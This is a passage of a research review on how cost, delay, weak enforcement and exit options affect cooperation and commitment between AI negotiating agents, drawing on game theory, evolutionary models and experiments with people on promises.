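# Evaluating Cooperation Between AI Agents When Commitments Are Costly, Delayed or Only Partly Enforceable

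## Commitments that cost something, take time or may not be enforced

A language model agent is a program that lets a large language model act as well as write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Firms and individuals now let such agents negotiate, buy and sell for them, and the person or firm an agent acts for is called its principal. Two agents with different principals can often both gain by cooperating, but each could gain more by letting the other down. Whether they cooperate then depends heavily on commitment, a statement or arrangement by which a party limits, or claims to limit, what it will do later. Many tests of cooperation between agents offer either no way to commit or commitments that cost nothing and always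 hold, whereas commitments between real firms usually fall between these extremes.

### A purchase in which one side pays first

Suppose the purchasing agents of two firms, a manufacturer and a parts distributor, agree that the manufacturer will pay 100 today and the distributor will ship the parts in a month. The parts are worth 130 to the manufacturer and cost the distributor 80 to obtain, so a completed sale leaves the manufacturer 30 better off and the distributor 20 better off. But once the distributor has been paid, it could keep the money and ship nothing, which would leave it 100 better off and the manufacturer 100 worse off.

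The figures are invented, but the situation is ordinary. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators on supplier deals with binding terms. The difficulty is much older than software. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, argues that people enter a mutually beneficial exchange only if they can recognise that it benefits them both and can commit to fulfilling their obligations. The two purchasing agents have recognised that their deal is mutually beneficial, but they may not be able to commit to carrying it out.

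Game theorists analyse a sequence like this by backward induction, working out the last decision first and reasoning back to the beginning. The distributor moves last and gets 100 from keeping the money or 20 from shipping, so it keeps the money if it cares only about its own payoff. The manufacturer's agent can foresee this, so it does not pay, and both firms end with nothing although a sale worth 50 to them jointly was available. This result is an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no party can do better by changing its own plan alone. It is also subgame perfect, which means that the same condition holds from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out plans that rely on a promise or threat that its maker would not carry out when the time came. Such an equilibrium describes what parties would do if each maximised its own payoff and expected the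 others to do the same. It is a benchmark for judging behaviour, and real behaviour often departs from it.

The manufacturer may also be able to buy elsewhere. If another vendor sells the same parts over the counter for 115, the manufacturer can gain 15 without trusting anyone. This gain is its outside option, meaning what a party receives if it declines a deal or leaves one. Outside options change how much trust a deal requires. The manufacturer should prepay if it puts the chance of delivery above about 77% when it has no alternative, or above about 88% when the other vendor is available.

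### Two standard games

In the purchase only one side can exploit the other. If the two firms instead swapped goods, each shipping on the same day without knowing whether the other had shipped, both could. That is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The version used throughout has the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, give to their agents:

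| | Firm B cooperates | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Firm A defects | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A firm defects when it chooses the uncooperative action. Cooperating lowers a firm's own payoff by 1 and raises the other firm's by 2, whatever the other firm does. Firm A therefore gets more by defecting, whether firm B cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). This makes defection a dominant action, meaning the best choice regardless of what the other side does. If both firms defect, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

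The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pool. Somebody multiplies the pool by a factor α, larger than 1 and smaller than n, and divides it equally among all players whatever they put in. Player i ends with

uᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Each unit contributed makes the group richer because α is larger than 1, but it makes the contributor poorer because α/n is smaller than 1. Tewolde and colleagues use three players (n = 3) and a factor of α = 1.5. If each player starts with 1, all three end with 1.5 when everyone contributes everything and with 1 when nobody contributes. If one player holds back while the other two contribute everything, that player ends with 2 and the contributors end with 1 each. Three firms paying for a shared warehouse that all of them can use, regardless of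 who paid, would face roughly this choice.

### Promises, contracts and mediators

The distributor's agent could promise delivery, but a promise or announcement that costs nothing and that nobody enforces is cheap talk. Cheap talk can help parties who already want the same thing to coordinate, but it doesn't change the payoffs of a social dilemma, so the dominant action stays dominant. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) argues that the problem is worse for AI agents than for people, because operators can start and terminate agents at will and an agent may have no stable reputation to lose. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) found that some models treat announcements as binding and others treat them as cheap talk.

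Binding only one side does not help much. If firm A irrevocably committed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, firm B would collect 3 by defecting. A commitment has to bind both parties or depend on what the other party does.

A contract can do this. Tewolde and colleagues define a contract as a set of payments between the players that depends on their actions and adds no new money to the game. Suppose a contract requires a firm that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. The lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Each firm now gets a higher payoff by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the purchase, the corresponding term would require a distributor that doesn't ship to return the 100, leaving it with nothing instead of the 20 it would have earned by shipping.

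A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for those who delegate their decision to it, following a plan that everybody can read beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such plan is to cooperate for both firms if both delegate, and to defect for a firm that delegates alone. A firm that expects the other to delegate then does better by delegating too, since it gets 2 rather than at most 1. Neither mediators nor contracts guarantee cooperation, though. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects still exists alongside the better one.

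Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "commitment devices" for mechanisms that can enforce commitments. Their examples include legal contracts, escrow (a third party holds the payment until delivery) and assurance contracts, in which pledges fall due only if enough other people pledge, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also lists reputation and hardware, and notes that each device depends on some social infrastructure. Such infrastructure costs money to run, takes time to act and sometimes fails.

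### Four departures from a free and binding commitment

A breach is a failure to do what an accepted agreement requires, and it is unilateral if the other side had complied so far. The enforcement probability, p, is the chance that a breach is detected and punished, and the penalty, F, is what a party loses if its breach is punished. Suppose the distributor's penalty is the refund of 100. If p is 0.9, breach leaves it with 10 on average, less than the 20 from shipping. If p is 0.5, breach leaves it with 50 on average. A distributor that maximises its expected payoff therefore honours the contract only in the first case, even though the wording is the same in both.

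Many things can make p fall below 1. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) separates devices that secure a commitment through cryptography from devices that rely on monitoring and on penalising defection, and the second kind works only as well as the monitoring does. Cryptography does not secure the parts purchase, because whether a crate holds the right parts is a physical fact. Chan and colleagues note that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes agreed terms automatically, cannot be used where it has no reliable digital connection to the physical facts. A principal might also shut down the agent that was supposed to perform. Much also depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority.

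Fees matter even when enforcement is perfect. A fee, f, is what a party pays to enter a commitment, whether or not the commitment is kept. If an escrow company never fails but charges each side 22, the manufacturer still comes out 8 ahead, but the distributor would lose 2, so it declines and the sale falls through. If the agents can renegotiate the price and settle on 105, each gains 3 and the sale goes ahead. The same agents would therefore fail to trade in a test with fixed prices but might reach a deal in one that allows bargaining. Fees also make it necessary to measure uptake, the share of parties that enter a commitment when it is offered, separately from compliance, the share of obligations that are kept once a commitment has been made. With an expensive escrow service, compliance could be perfect among the few firms that use it while trade barely increases.

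Delay, d, is the time between an act and the response to it, or between a breach and its penalty. Suppose a court will certainly order the distributor to pay back the 100, but only after a year, and each month there is a 5% chance that the distributor closes down and can't be made to pay. The chance that it is still there to pay after a year is about 54%. When the distributor decides whether to ship, the expected penalty is therefore about 54, and breach leaves it with about 46 on average, again more than it earns by shipping. Slow responses also do damage in repeated dealings. If the firms trade every month and the manufacturer needs three months to discover that the crates contain scrap, it will have paid three times before it stops.

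Exit means leaving an interaction or agreement before it is completed. A week after the manufacturer pays, another buyer offers the distributor 140 for the same parts. The distributor returns the 100, sells to the other buyer and makes 60 instead of 20. The manufacturer gets its money back, but its production line sits idle. Whether this is a breach depends on whether the agreement allowed withdrawal on those terms. The distributor can also gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving. If the manufacturer has already spent the 100 and expects no refund, its agent would rationally pay another 40 to get parts worth 130, even though the whole purchase then loses money. This is renegotiation, which means replacing agreed terms with new ones after one side has already acted on the old ones. Economists call the exposure it creates the hold-up problem.

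Yet being able to leave also protects people. A manufacturer that pays in four instalments of 25, and may leave after the first missed shipment, risks 25 rather than 100. The other side's readiness to leave can also restrain a bargainer before any agreement exists. PYMNTS describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which opposing agents routinely walked away from one built to be ruthless. A test that forbids leaving removes this protection along with the danger.

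### Why tests at the extremes may mislead

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the dominant strategy when agents can't make commitments, and cooperation is dominant under a well-designed contract that is free and certain to be enforced. In both cases, an agent only has to find the action that is best whatever the other agent does. In CoopEval, where contracts were free and certain to be enforced, agents mostly defected without a mechanism and mostly cooperated under contracts. These results show that models can respond to unmistakable incentives, but not how weak an incentive can become before it stops working.

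Suppose one agent weighs the expected penalty for breaching an agreement against the gain, while another treats any signed agreement as binding. Both defect when there is no agreement and cooperate when every agreement is enforced, but they could behave very differently when enforcement is partial. In a market where courts punish three in ten breaches, the first agent may take the second one's money. Signing a free contract also doesn't reveal how much an agent would pay for protection. When software carries out every term automatically, an agent may have no opportunity to breach, so nobody learns whether it would have kept its word.

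Theoretical work often makes the same simplification. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) works out what share of their rewards agents should commit to passing on to one another, but leaves open how to enforce the commitment. That omission is reasonable if other work addresses enforcement. Wyse and colleagues, whose benchmark CT-Bench has agents negotiate contracts in a board game, list variations in enforcement, the costs of forming contracts, penalties for defection and opportunities for renegotiation as future work.

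### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish which combinations of p, F, f and d would make cooperation worthwhile for parties that maximise their payoffs, but not whether any actual agent behaves this way. Experiments with people show how decision makers respond to weak enforcement when their own money is at stake, but people are also influenced by guilt, habit and reputation, which a language model may lack. In controlled games with language models, researchers can vary one condition at a time over thousands of runs, but the games are artificial. Many use self-play, in which copies of one model take every role, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is over-represented in their training data. Simulated contracts and markets add bargaining and the passage of time, but make it harder to tell what caused a result. Evidence from real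 trade is the most relevant and the scarcest. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 of the company's employees struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human sign-off, and the owners handed over the goods in person afterwards. This is good evidence that agents can reach agreements, but because the participants were volunteers from one office and the company had promised them that the exchanges would go ahead, it reveals very little about what agents do when an agreement might not hold.

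## Theory: how much enforcement cooperation needs

For parties that maximise their own payoffs, simple algebra shows how much enforcement an agreement needs. Suppose both firms in the prisoner's dilemma sign an agreement to cooperate. A signer that defects still gains 1 whatever the other firm does, but now runs a risk p of losing the penalty F. Cooperating is its best choice if

pF > 1.

With a penalty of 2, for example, enforcement has to work more than half the time. The condition is the same whether a defector pays the penalty to a third party or to a partner that cooperated.

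A signer has already paid the fee f before deciding whether to defect, so f does not appear here. It does affect the earlier decision to sign: an agreement that holds raises each firm's payoff from 1 to 2, so signing is worthwhile only if f is below 1. With f = 0 and p = 1, as in CoopEval, any penalty above 1 is enough to deter defection.

When pF is below 1, two payoff maximisers would both defect after signing. They can foresee this, so neither signs, and uptake and cooperation both fall to zero. But if some firms keep their word regardless, a payoff maximiser that signs with one of them and then defects ends with 3 − pF − f on average, which can easily exceed the 1 it would get without an agreement. Weak enforcement may therefore attract signers who intend to cheat.

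Whether honest firms should still sign depends on how many cheats there are and on who receives the penalties. Suppose the expected penalty is 0.5 and the fee is 0.1. If penalties go to a third party, a firm that always keeps its word should sign only if it expects more than 55% of its partners to keep theirs. If cheats pay their victims instead, the threshold falls to 40%. These payments can insure honest firms against being cheated even when enforcement is too weak to deter anyone.

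### When the penalty is late or the breacher has gone

A penalty that arrives late has less weight. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It is below 1 if a party is impatient, could earn interest in the meantime or might not be around to collect. A penalty that falls d periods after the breach therefore counts for only δ^d of its size. A breacher may also escape by leaving first, for example by closing its account or moving its money. If the chance of escape is e, cooperation requires

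p(1 − e)δ^d F > 1.

Take a penalty of 4, a 50% chance of detection and punishment, a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of three periods and a 40% chance of escape. The expected penalty, in today's terms, depends on which of these weaknesses are present:

| Weaknesses present | Calculation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.00 |
| Uncertain enforcement | 0.5 × 4 | 2.00 |
| Delay | 0.9³ × 4 | 2.92 |
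| Exit | 0.6 × 4 | 2.40 |
| Uncertain enforcement and delay | 0.5 × 0.9³ × 4 | 1.46 |
| Uncertain enforcement and exit | 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 | 1.20 |
| Delay and exit | 0.6 × 0.9³ × 4 | 1.75 |
| All three | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9³ × 4 | 0.87 |

Cooperation survives any one or two of the weaknesses but fails when all three occur together. An experimenter who introduced them only one or two at a time would see payoff-maximising agents cooperate in every trial and might wrongly conclude that the agreement was robust.

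Small changes are enough to restore cooperation in this example. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.58, raising F from 4 to 4.6 or lowering e from 0.4 to 0.31 would each bring the expected penalty back above 1. Shortening the delay from three periods to one would raise it to 1.08 if the chance of escape stayed the same. But escape takes time, so a faster process should also catch more breachers before they leave. If the 40% chance of escape comes from a steady risk of about 16% per period, a one-period delay would raise the expected penalty to about 1.52. The simple product is therefore correct only when the delay and the chance of escape are independent, and in practice they often won't be.

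It is also unclear whose δ to use. An agent that acts for a firm should weigh later losses as the firm would, but a language model may not.

### Why a larger penalty is not always available

Economists have studied the trade-off between p and F mainly in crime and regulation. Polinsky and Shavell survey this work in *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008). They credit Jeremy Bentham with the formula that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the expected fine equals the harm. They credit Gary Becker with the more radical argument that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, because detection is expensive and fines are cheap. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 1% chance of punishment would be enough to deter defection if the penalty were larger than 100.

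A party can't lose more than it has. If an agent controls an account holding 3 and nobody else is liable for its debts, a contract with a penalty of 100 has an effective penalty of 3. Enforcement must then work more than a third of the time, even without delay or exit. Making the principal liable raises the effective penalty, as long as the injured party can find the principal.

Mistakes weaken deterrence too. Polinsky and Shavell consider two kinds, letting off a party that broke the rules and punishing one that kept them. If their probabilities are ε_A and ε_C for a party that the enforcer examines, the condition in the prisoner's dilemma becomes

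p(1 − ε_A − ε_C)F > 1.

Wrongful punishment reduces deterrence because a party that may be punished anyway gains less by behaving well. Suppose an enforcer examines half of all dealings, the penalty is 4 and goes to a third party, and both error rates are 20%. Cheating then raises the expected penalty by 1.2, so complying is still the better choice. But an honest signer expects to lose 0.4 through wrongful punishment, which discourages signing just as a 0.4 increase in the fee would. It will sign only if the fee is below 0.6.

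A bond stops a party from escaping the penalty by leaving. Each party deposits money with a third party before the deal and forfeits it if the third party finds a breach. In the worked example, a bond of 4 would eliminate the 40% chance of escape and raise the expected penalty from 0.87 to 1.46.

But the bond also ties up money. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting back 4 after three periods without interest is worth only 2.92 today. The cost of 1.08 exceeds the 1 each party gains from cooperation, so neither would sign. A bond of 2.8 would barely be enough, with an expected penalty of 1.02 and a cost of 0.76. The parties would cooperate but lose about three quarters of the benefit, unless the holder of the bond paid them interest.

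### Repeated dealings

Parties that expect to meet again can punish each other without outside help. Suppose two firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cooperates until it sees the other defect, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If a defection goes unseen for k rounds, where k = 1 means the other firm can respond in the next round, the defector collects 3 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every later round. It would have received 2 in every round by cooperating.

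The defector gains 1 per round for k rounds and loses 1 per round from then on. In today's terms, the gains are worth (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) and the losses δ^k/(1 − δ). Cooperation can last only if the losses are at least as large, which means that

δ^k ≥ 1/2.

The minimum δ is 0.50 for k = 1, about 0.79 for k = 3 and about 0.94 for k = 12. If δ represents only the chance of another round, these thresholds correspond to relationships with an expected length of about 2, 5 and 18 rounds.

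*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves more generally that, for k = 1, compliance with a repeated contract can be part of an equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here R is the payoff when both sides comply, T is the payoff from cheating a partner that complies, and P is the payoff when both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma this again gives (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. The theorem applies only if both parties learn of every violation with certainty after each round.

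If a firm instead notices each defection only with probability p, and otherwise never learns of it, the requirement in the prisoner's dilemma becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + p). Sustaining cooperation then requires a δ of at least 0.67 if the firm notices half of all defections, and at least 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

However, late or patchy information doesn't rule out cooperation between sufficiently patient parties. The folk theorem, a classic result, shows that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends this theorem to games where players observe each other's actions after fixed delays that differ from pair to pair. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to random delays, including cases where some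 information never arrives.

These theorems show only that cooperation is possible, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If both players know which round is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and so on back to the start.

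### Compliance when each side can foresee the other's plan

In theory, a single deal can also hold without any enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* considers "resolute" parties, which choose a complete plan before the deal and follow it even when they could gain by breaking it. Suppose the distributor in the parts purchase is resolute and the manufacturer can tell what it plans to do. The manufacturer will pay only if the distributor plans to ship, so the distributor earns 20 by planning to ship and nothing by planning to keep the money.

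The manufacturer might learn the plan from the distributor's past conduct or, if both parties are AI agents, by simulating the other agent. This requirement is hard to meet because a principal could change its agent's instructions after the payment arrives, which would make a simulation of the old agent useless.

Even with perfect foresight, the argument rules out only breaches large enough to make the other side refuse the deal. Suppose the distributor plans to send 80% of the parts, and their value and cost fall in proportion. The manufacturer pays 100 for parts worth 104, so it is still better off than with no deal. The distributor spends 64 instead of 80 and earns 36 instead of 20. A resolute distributor would choose this plan, and a manufacturer with no better alternative would knowingly accept it. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that institutions such as repeated dealing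 may be needed to deter smaller breaches.

### Costly commitments in evolving populations

Evolutionary game theory models a population in which each player follows a simple rule and tends to copy the rules of players who earn more, so no one has to calculate an equilibrium. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and colleagues have used such models for more than a decade to study commitments that cost something to arrange. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) modelled players who propose an agreement before the game and settle in advance how much compensation a player who breaks it must pay. Cooperation was substantial as long as the cost of arranging the agreement stayed within certain limits.

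*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* compares the cost of arranging an agreement to an attorney's fee for drawing up a contract, and reports that it can be worth bearing if the compensation is high enough but not too high. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, players who could predict their partner's intentions did better by skipping the agreement when they were confident enough in the prediction, especially when agreements were costly. Defectors easily exploited players who skipped it on weak evidence.

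Compensation only gives players a reason to comply once they have joined. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), Han argued that earlier models had left out the possibility of encouraging players to join. Letting players leave later is one way to make joining more attractive, and *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) tested whether this helps.

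Their game has two stages. In the first, each player accepts or refuses a commitment, which forms only if both accept. Each player pays a cost ε if the commitment forms and nothing otherwise. In the second stage, each player cooperates, defects or exits. If either exits, both receive an exit payoff σ, between 0 and 1. The other payoffs are each 1 less than in the prisoner's dilemma used here, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1.

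A strategy specifies whether to accept the commitment, which action to take if it forms and which to take if it doesn't, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies. Song and Han calculated the share of time a population of 100 players would spend using each one.

Letting players leave the game raised acceptance only slightly, although the effect was larger when commitments were expensive. Cooperation fell almost to zero once commitments had any cost. More players left when the exit payoff was higher.

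The reason is that breaking the commitment carries no penalty in this version of the game. The option to leave makes signing safer, because a player can secure σ instead of risking −1 against a defector. But it gives players no reason to keep the commitment after both have signed. Defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating against any partner that stays, and a player that expects its partner to defect does best to leave.

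Song and Han then added an institution that gives a reward u, and compared two rules for who receives it. The strict rule rewards only players who sign and then cooperate. The flexible rule rewards all players who sign and then don't defect, so a player can collect the reward and leave.

Under the strict rule with an exit payoff of 0.1, cooperation became widespread once the reward exceeded about 0.75. A payoff maximiser would need a reward above 1 to prefer cooperating to defecting. The model's threshold is probably lower because players copy one another's strategies imperfectly and the result depends on how all 18 strategies fare against each other. The 0.75 figure is therefore not a measure of the reward needed to persuade an individual agent to cooperate.

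The flexible rule also discouraged defection, but it gave players no extra reason to cooperate rather than leave, because they received u either way. As the exit payoff rose, strategies that signed and then left displaced the conditional cooperators. Under the strict rule, a higher exit payoff mainly hurt players who signed intending to defect, and conditional cooperators remained common.

More cooperation did not always make the population better off. When the reward was 0.5 or less, the flexible rule produced higher total payoffs than the strict rule over a wide range of exit payoffs, because it let players take a good alternative when they had one. With an exit payoff of 0.9 and a commitment cost of 0.1, two players who sign and cooperate each end with 0.9 before any reward, the same as they would get by staying out. High commitment costs shifted the advantage back towards the strict rule,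 and when they were high enough, the population made a net loss even though most players cooperated.

These results describe single encounters between randomly matched players who learn by imitation. They may be relevant to a market where operators copy whichever agent earns the most, but they don't predict how a particular language model will reason when somebody offers it a contract.

### Contracts that courts cannot fully enforce

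If a buyer can see exactly what a seller does and a court will enforce any payment, writing a good contract is easy. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two traditions in the theory of incentives, describes a contract in which the buyer pays the seller's costs plus a small bonus if the seller does what was agreed, and nothing otherwise. Most real contracts, however, are incomplete. They don't cover everything that might happen, or they depend on facts that the parties can observe but cannot prove to a court. The manufacturer may know that the parts it received are shoddy but be unable to prove it, so p is zero for that part of the bargain.

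A relational contract is an agreement, or part of one, that the parties keep only because they value their future dealings. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, works out how much such an agreement can support. Let s be what the two parties earn together in each period if the relationship continues, and s₀ what they would earn together if it ended. If D is the amount of money that depends on good faith in any one period, then

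D ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s₀).

The right-hand side is the present value of everything the parties would lose if their cooperation broke down. If a party could gain more than this by breaking its word, no informal promise would be enough to stop it.

Suppose the manufacturer and the distributor trade every month, and no court will enforce delivery. The distributor saves 80 by not shipping, and each sale creates a joint gain of 50. The inequality holds if δ is at least 80/130, or about 0.62. But at the agreed price of 100, the distributor earns only 20 a month, so it will keep shipping only if δ is at least 0.80. A higher price would help because it gives more of the joint gain to the distributor, the side tempted to cheat. At a price of 130, the distributor would earn the full 50, and a δ of about 0.62 would be enough.

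Outside options make relational contracts harder to sustain. If the manufacturer can earn 15 a month by buying over the counter, a breakdown costs the two parties only 35 a month, and δ must be at least 0.70 even at the best price.

Formal contracts can have the same effect. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) analyses a firm that wants to reward a worker for contributions that no court could measure. The firm can promise an informal bonus for good work and also sign a formal contract based on an imperfect measure, such as the quantity of output regardless of quality.

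With the informal bonus alone, the firm keeps its promise only if the bonus is smaller than the present value of its future profits from the relationship. In a numerical example, a small drop in the firm's patience is enough to make the agreement fail. With a discount rate of 5% per period, the firm can credibly promise the ideal bonus of 1. At 7% the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10% the firm can't credibly promise any.

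Adding a formal contract can help or hurt, depending on whether the firm can fall back on it after breaking a promise. If the formal contract is profitable by itself, the firm can fall back on it and so has less to lose by cheating its worker. Baker and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate formal measure makes every informal promise worthless. A formal contract that would lose money by itself is no use as a fallback, but combining it with an informal bonus can make the relationship more profitable. The firm then has more to lose by cheating, so it can credibly promise a larger bonus.

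The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows both effects. If the firms respond to a defection by moving to a formal arrangement that pays each of them 1.5 per round instead of 1, the lowest discount factor that supports cooperation rises from 0.50 to 0.67, because they lose less when cooperation ends. If there is no such fallback, but a court imposes an expected penalty of 0.5 on a firm that breaks the agreement, the lowest discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

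Enforcement that would be useless in a single encounter can therefore make a large difference when the parties may meet again. The agreement in the worked example failed because its expected penalty was only 0.87. It would hold if each round had about an 11% chance of being followed by another and a breach ended cooperation for good. Whether weak enforcement is enough depends on how likely the parties are to meet again, so an experiment that doesn't specify this likelihood will be hard to interpret.

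### Breaches that leave nobody worse off

Enforcement is not always meant to prevent every breach. Suppose again that another buyer offers 140 for the parts after the manufacturer has paid its 100. The distributor could refund the 100 and pay another 30 to replace the manufacturer's lost gain, which would leave the manufacturer as well off as if the parts had arrived. The distributor would make 140 − 80 − 30 = 30, instead of the 20 it would earn by keeping the contract. Lawyers and economists call this an efficient breach, because the parts go to a buyer who values them more than the manufacturer does and nobody is worse off.

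As in Polinsky and Shavell's account of fines, a party that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will go ahead only when its gain exceeds that harm. If the other buyer had offered 120, the distributor would have made only 10 after paying compensation, so it would have kept its contract.

This works only if compensation is accurate and reliable. If a court makes the distributor pay the full 130 only half the time, the expected cost of a breach is 65. The distributor could then ship nothing, keep the 100 and come out 35 ahead on average, even without another buyer. Under Bentham's formula, the court would have to order a payment of 260 in the cases where it enforces payment. That may be more than the distributor has, and a wrongful order for that amount could ruin an honest firm. Compensation is also hard to set when the harm is difficult to measure, such as when a missing part stops a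 production line for an unknown length of time.

Even under strict enforcement, the better offer need not be lost, because the distributor can ask the manufacturer to release it from the contract. The distributor would pay up to 40 for release and the manufacturer would accept anything above 30, so both would gain from a price between the two. Agreeing on a price takes time, though, and a general willingness to reopen contracts creates the hold-up problem.

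In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 2, so the defector could never compensate the partner and still come out ahead. Researchers who use that game can therefore count every defection as a failure of cooperation. In a simulated market where prices change after the parties sign a contract, they also need to record whether the party that broke it paid for the harm, and whether the two sides together ended up better or worse off.

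## Experiments with people: promises, weak enforcement and the choice to leave

The calculations so far describe parties that maximise their own payoffs. But people playing for real money keep many promises they could profitably break, and their response to enforcement depends on more than the size of pF.

### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had 230 pairs of people play a one-off game that resembles the parts purchase. Player A can stay out, and then both players get $5. If A goes in, player B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a 5/6 chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14. Cooperating costs B $4 and is worth $10 to A on average.

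Since cheating carries no penalty, a payoff-maximising B would take the $14, and A would stay out. Without notes, however, 44% of Bs cooperated and 56% of As went in. When B could first send A a written note, these figures rose to 67% and 74%, and the share of pairs in which A went in and B cooperated rose from 20% to 50%. Notes from A to B had no such effect, so the improvement depended on the note coming from the player who could cheat.

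Many of B's notes contained a promise. Among Bs who could write, 79% of those who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. This gap overstates the effect of promising, because people who already intend to cooperate are more likely to promise. Comparing the games with and without notes avoids this problem and shows an increase of about 23 percentage points in B's rate of cooperation.

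Charness and Dufwenberg also ran the game with an outside option of $7 for each player. Fewer As went in (23% without notes and 47% with them), and fewer Bs cooperated (25% and 49%), although B's gain from cheating was still $4. The statistical evidence for the change in B's behaviour is weaker, but it suggests that an outside option can affect compliance as well as uptake.

Charness and Dufwenberg propose that people keep such promises because they feel guilty when they let others down. Let τ be the probability of cooperation that B thinks A expects, and let γ measure how sensitive B is to guilt. Cheating is then worth 14 − 10γτ to B and cooperating is worth 10, so B cooperates if γτ is above 0.4. With γ = 0.6, B would cheat if τ were 0.5 but cooperate if it were 0.8. On this account, a promise makes B more likely to cooperate by raising A's expectations.

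Players' reported beliefs fit this explanation. In the $5 game with notes from B, Bs who cooperated guessed on average that As put the chance of cooperation at 73%, while Bs who cheated guessed 45%. But people who plan to cooperate may simply assume that others can predict it. Reputation with the experimenters does not seem to explain the cooperation, since *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a double-blind version.

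Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the partner's expectation. In each of eight rounds, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs, and most promised to cooperate. The computer then picked one member of each pair to make B's choice, here between €14 and €10. In half the pairs it also replaced the other member with someone from a different pair. The decision maker knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat. The new partner did not know about the switch, so they still had the same reason to expect cooperation.

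People who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time with the partner they had promised, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received someone else's promise. Their beliefs about what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two cases, so a desire to meet expectations alone would not explain the gap. After a switch, people cooperated at nearly the same rate whether or not the new partner had received a promise (54% against 52%). Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word. Guilt may still be the emotion behind this preference, but breaking one's word, rather than disappointing someone, seems to trigger it.

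This distinction matters for AI agents because an operator can replace one halfway through a deal. If agents behaved like Vanberg's participants, a replacement would give little weight to its predecessor's promises, even after reading them.

Unenforced agreements can also help larger groups. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight people repeatedly draw on a shared resource that each was tempted to overuse. Talking improved the outcome even when nobody could enforce the agreement. Letting members fine one another without discussion helped much less, because the fines and the cost of imposing them used up most of the gain. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them.

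### Promises that people must make, may make or pay to make

The players in these games could promise freely. Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, varied whether promising was compulsory and whether it cost anything. They used a centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass it on.

Their game has five players, each with one turn. If player i takes, the game ends, player i gets 10 × i points and the other four get 5 each. If all five pass, everyone gets 30. The fifth player would get 50 by taking and 30 by passing, so by backward induction a payoff-maximising first player takes 10 on the first turn. The group then earns 30 points instead of the 150 it would earn if everyone passed.

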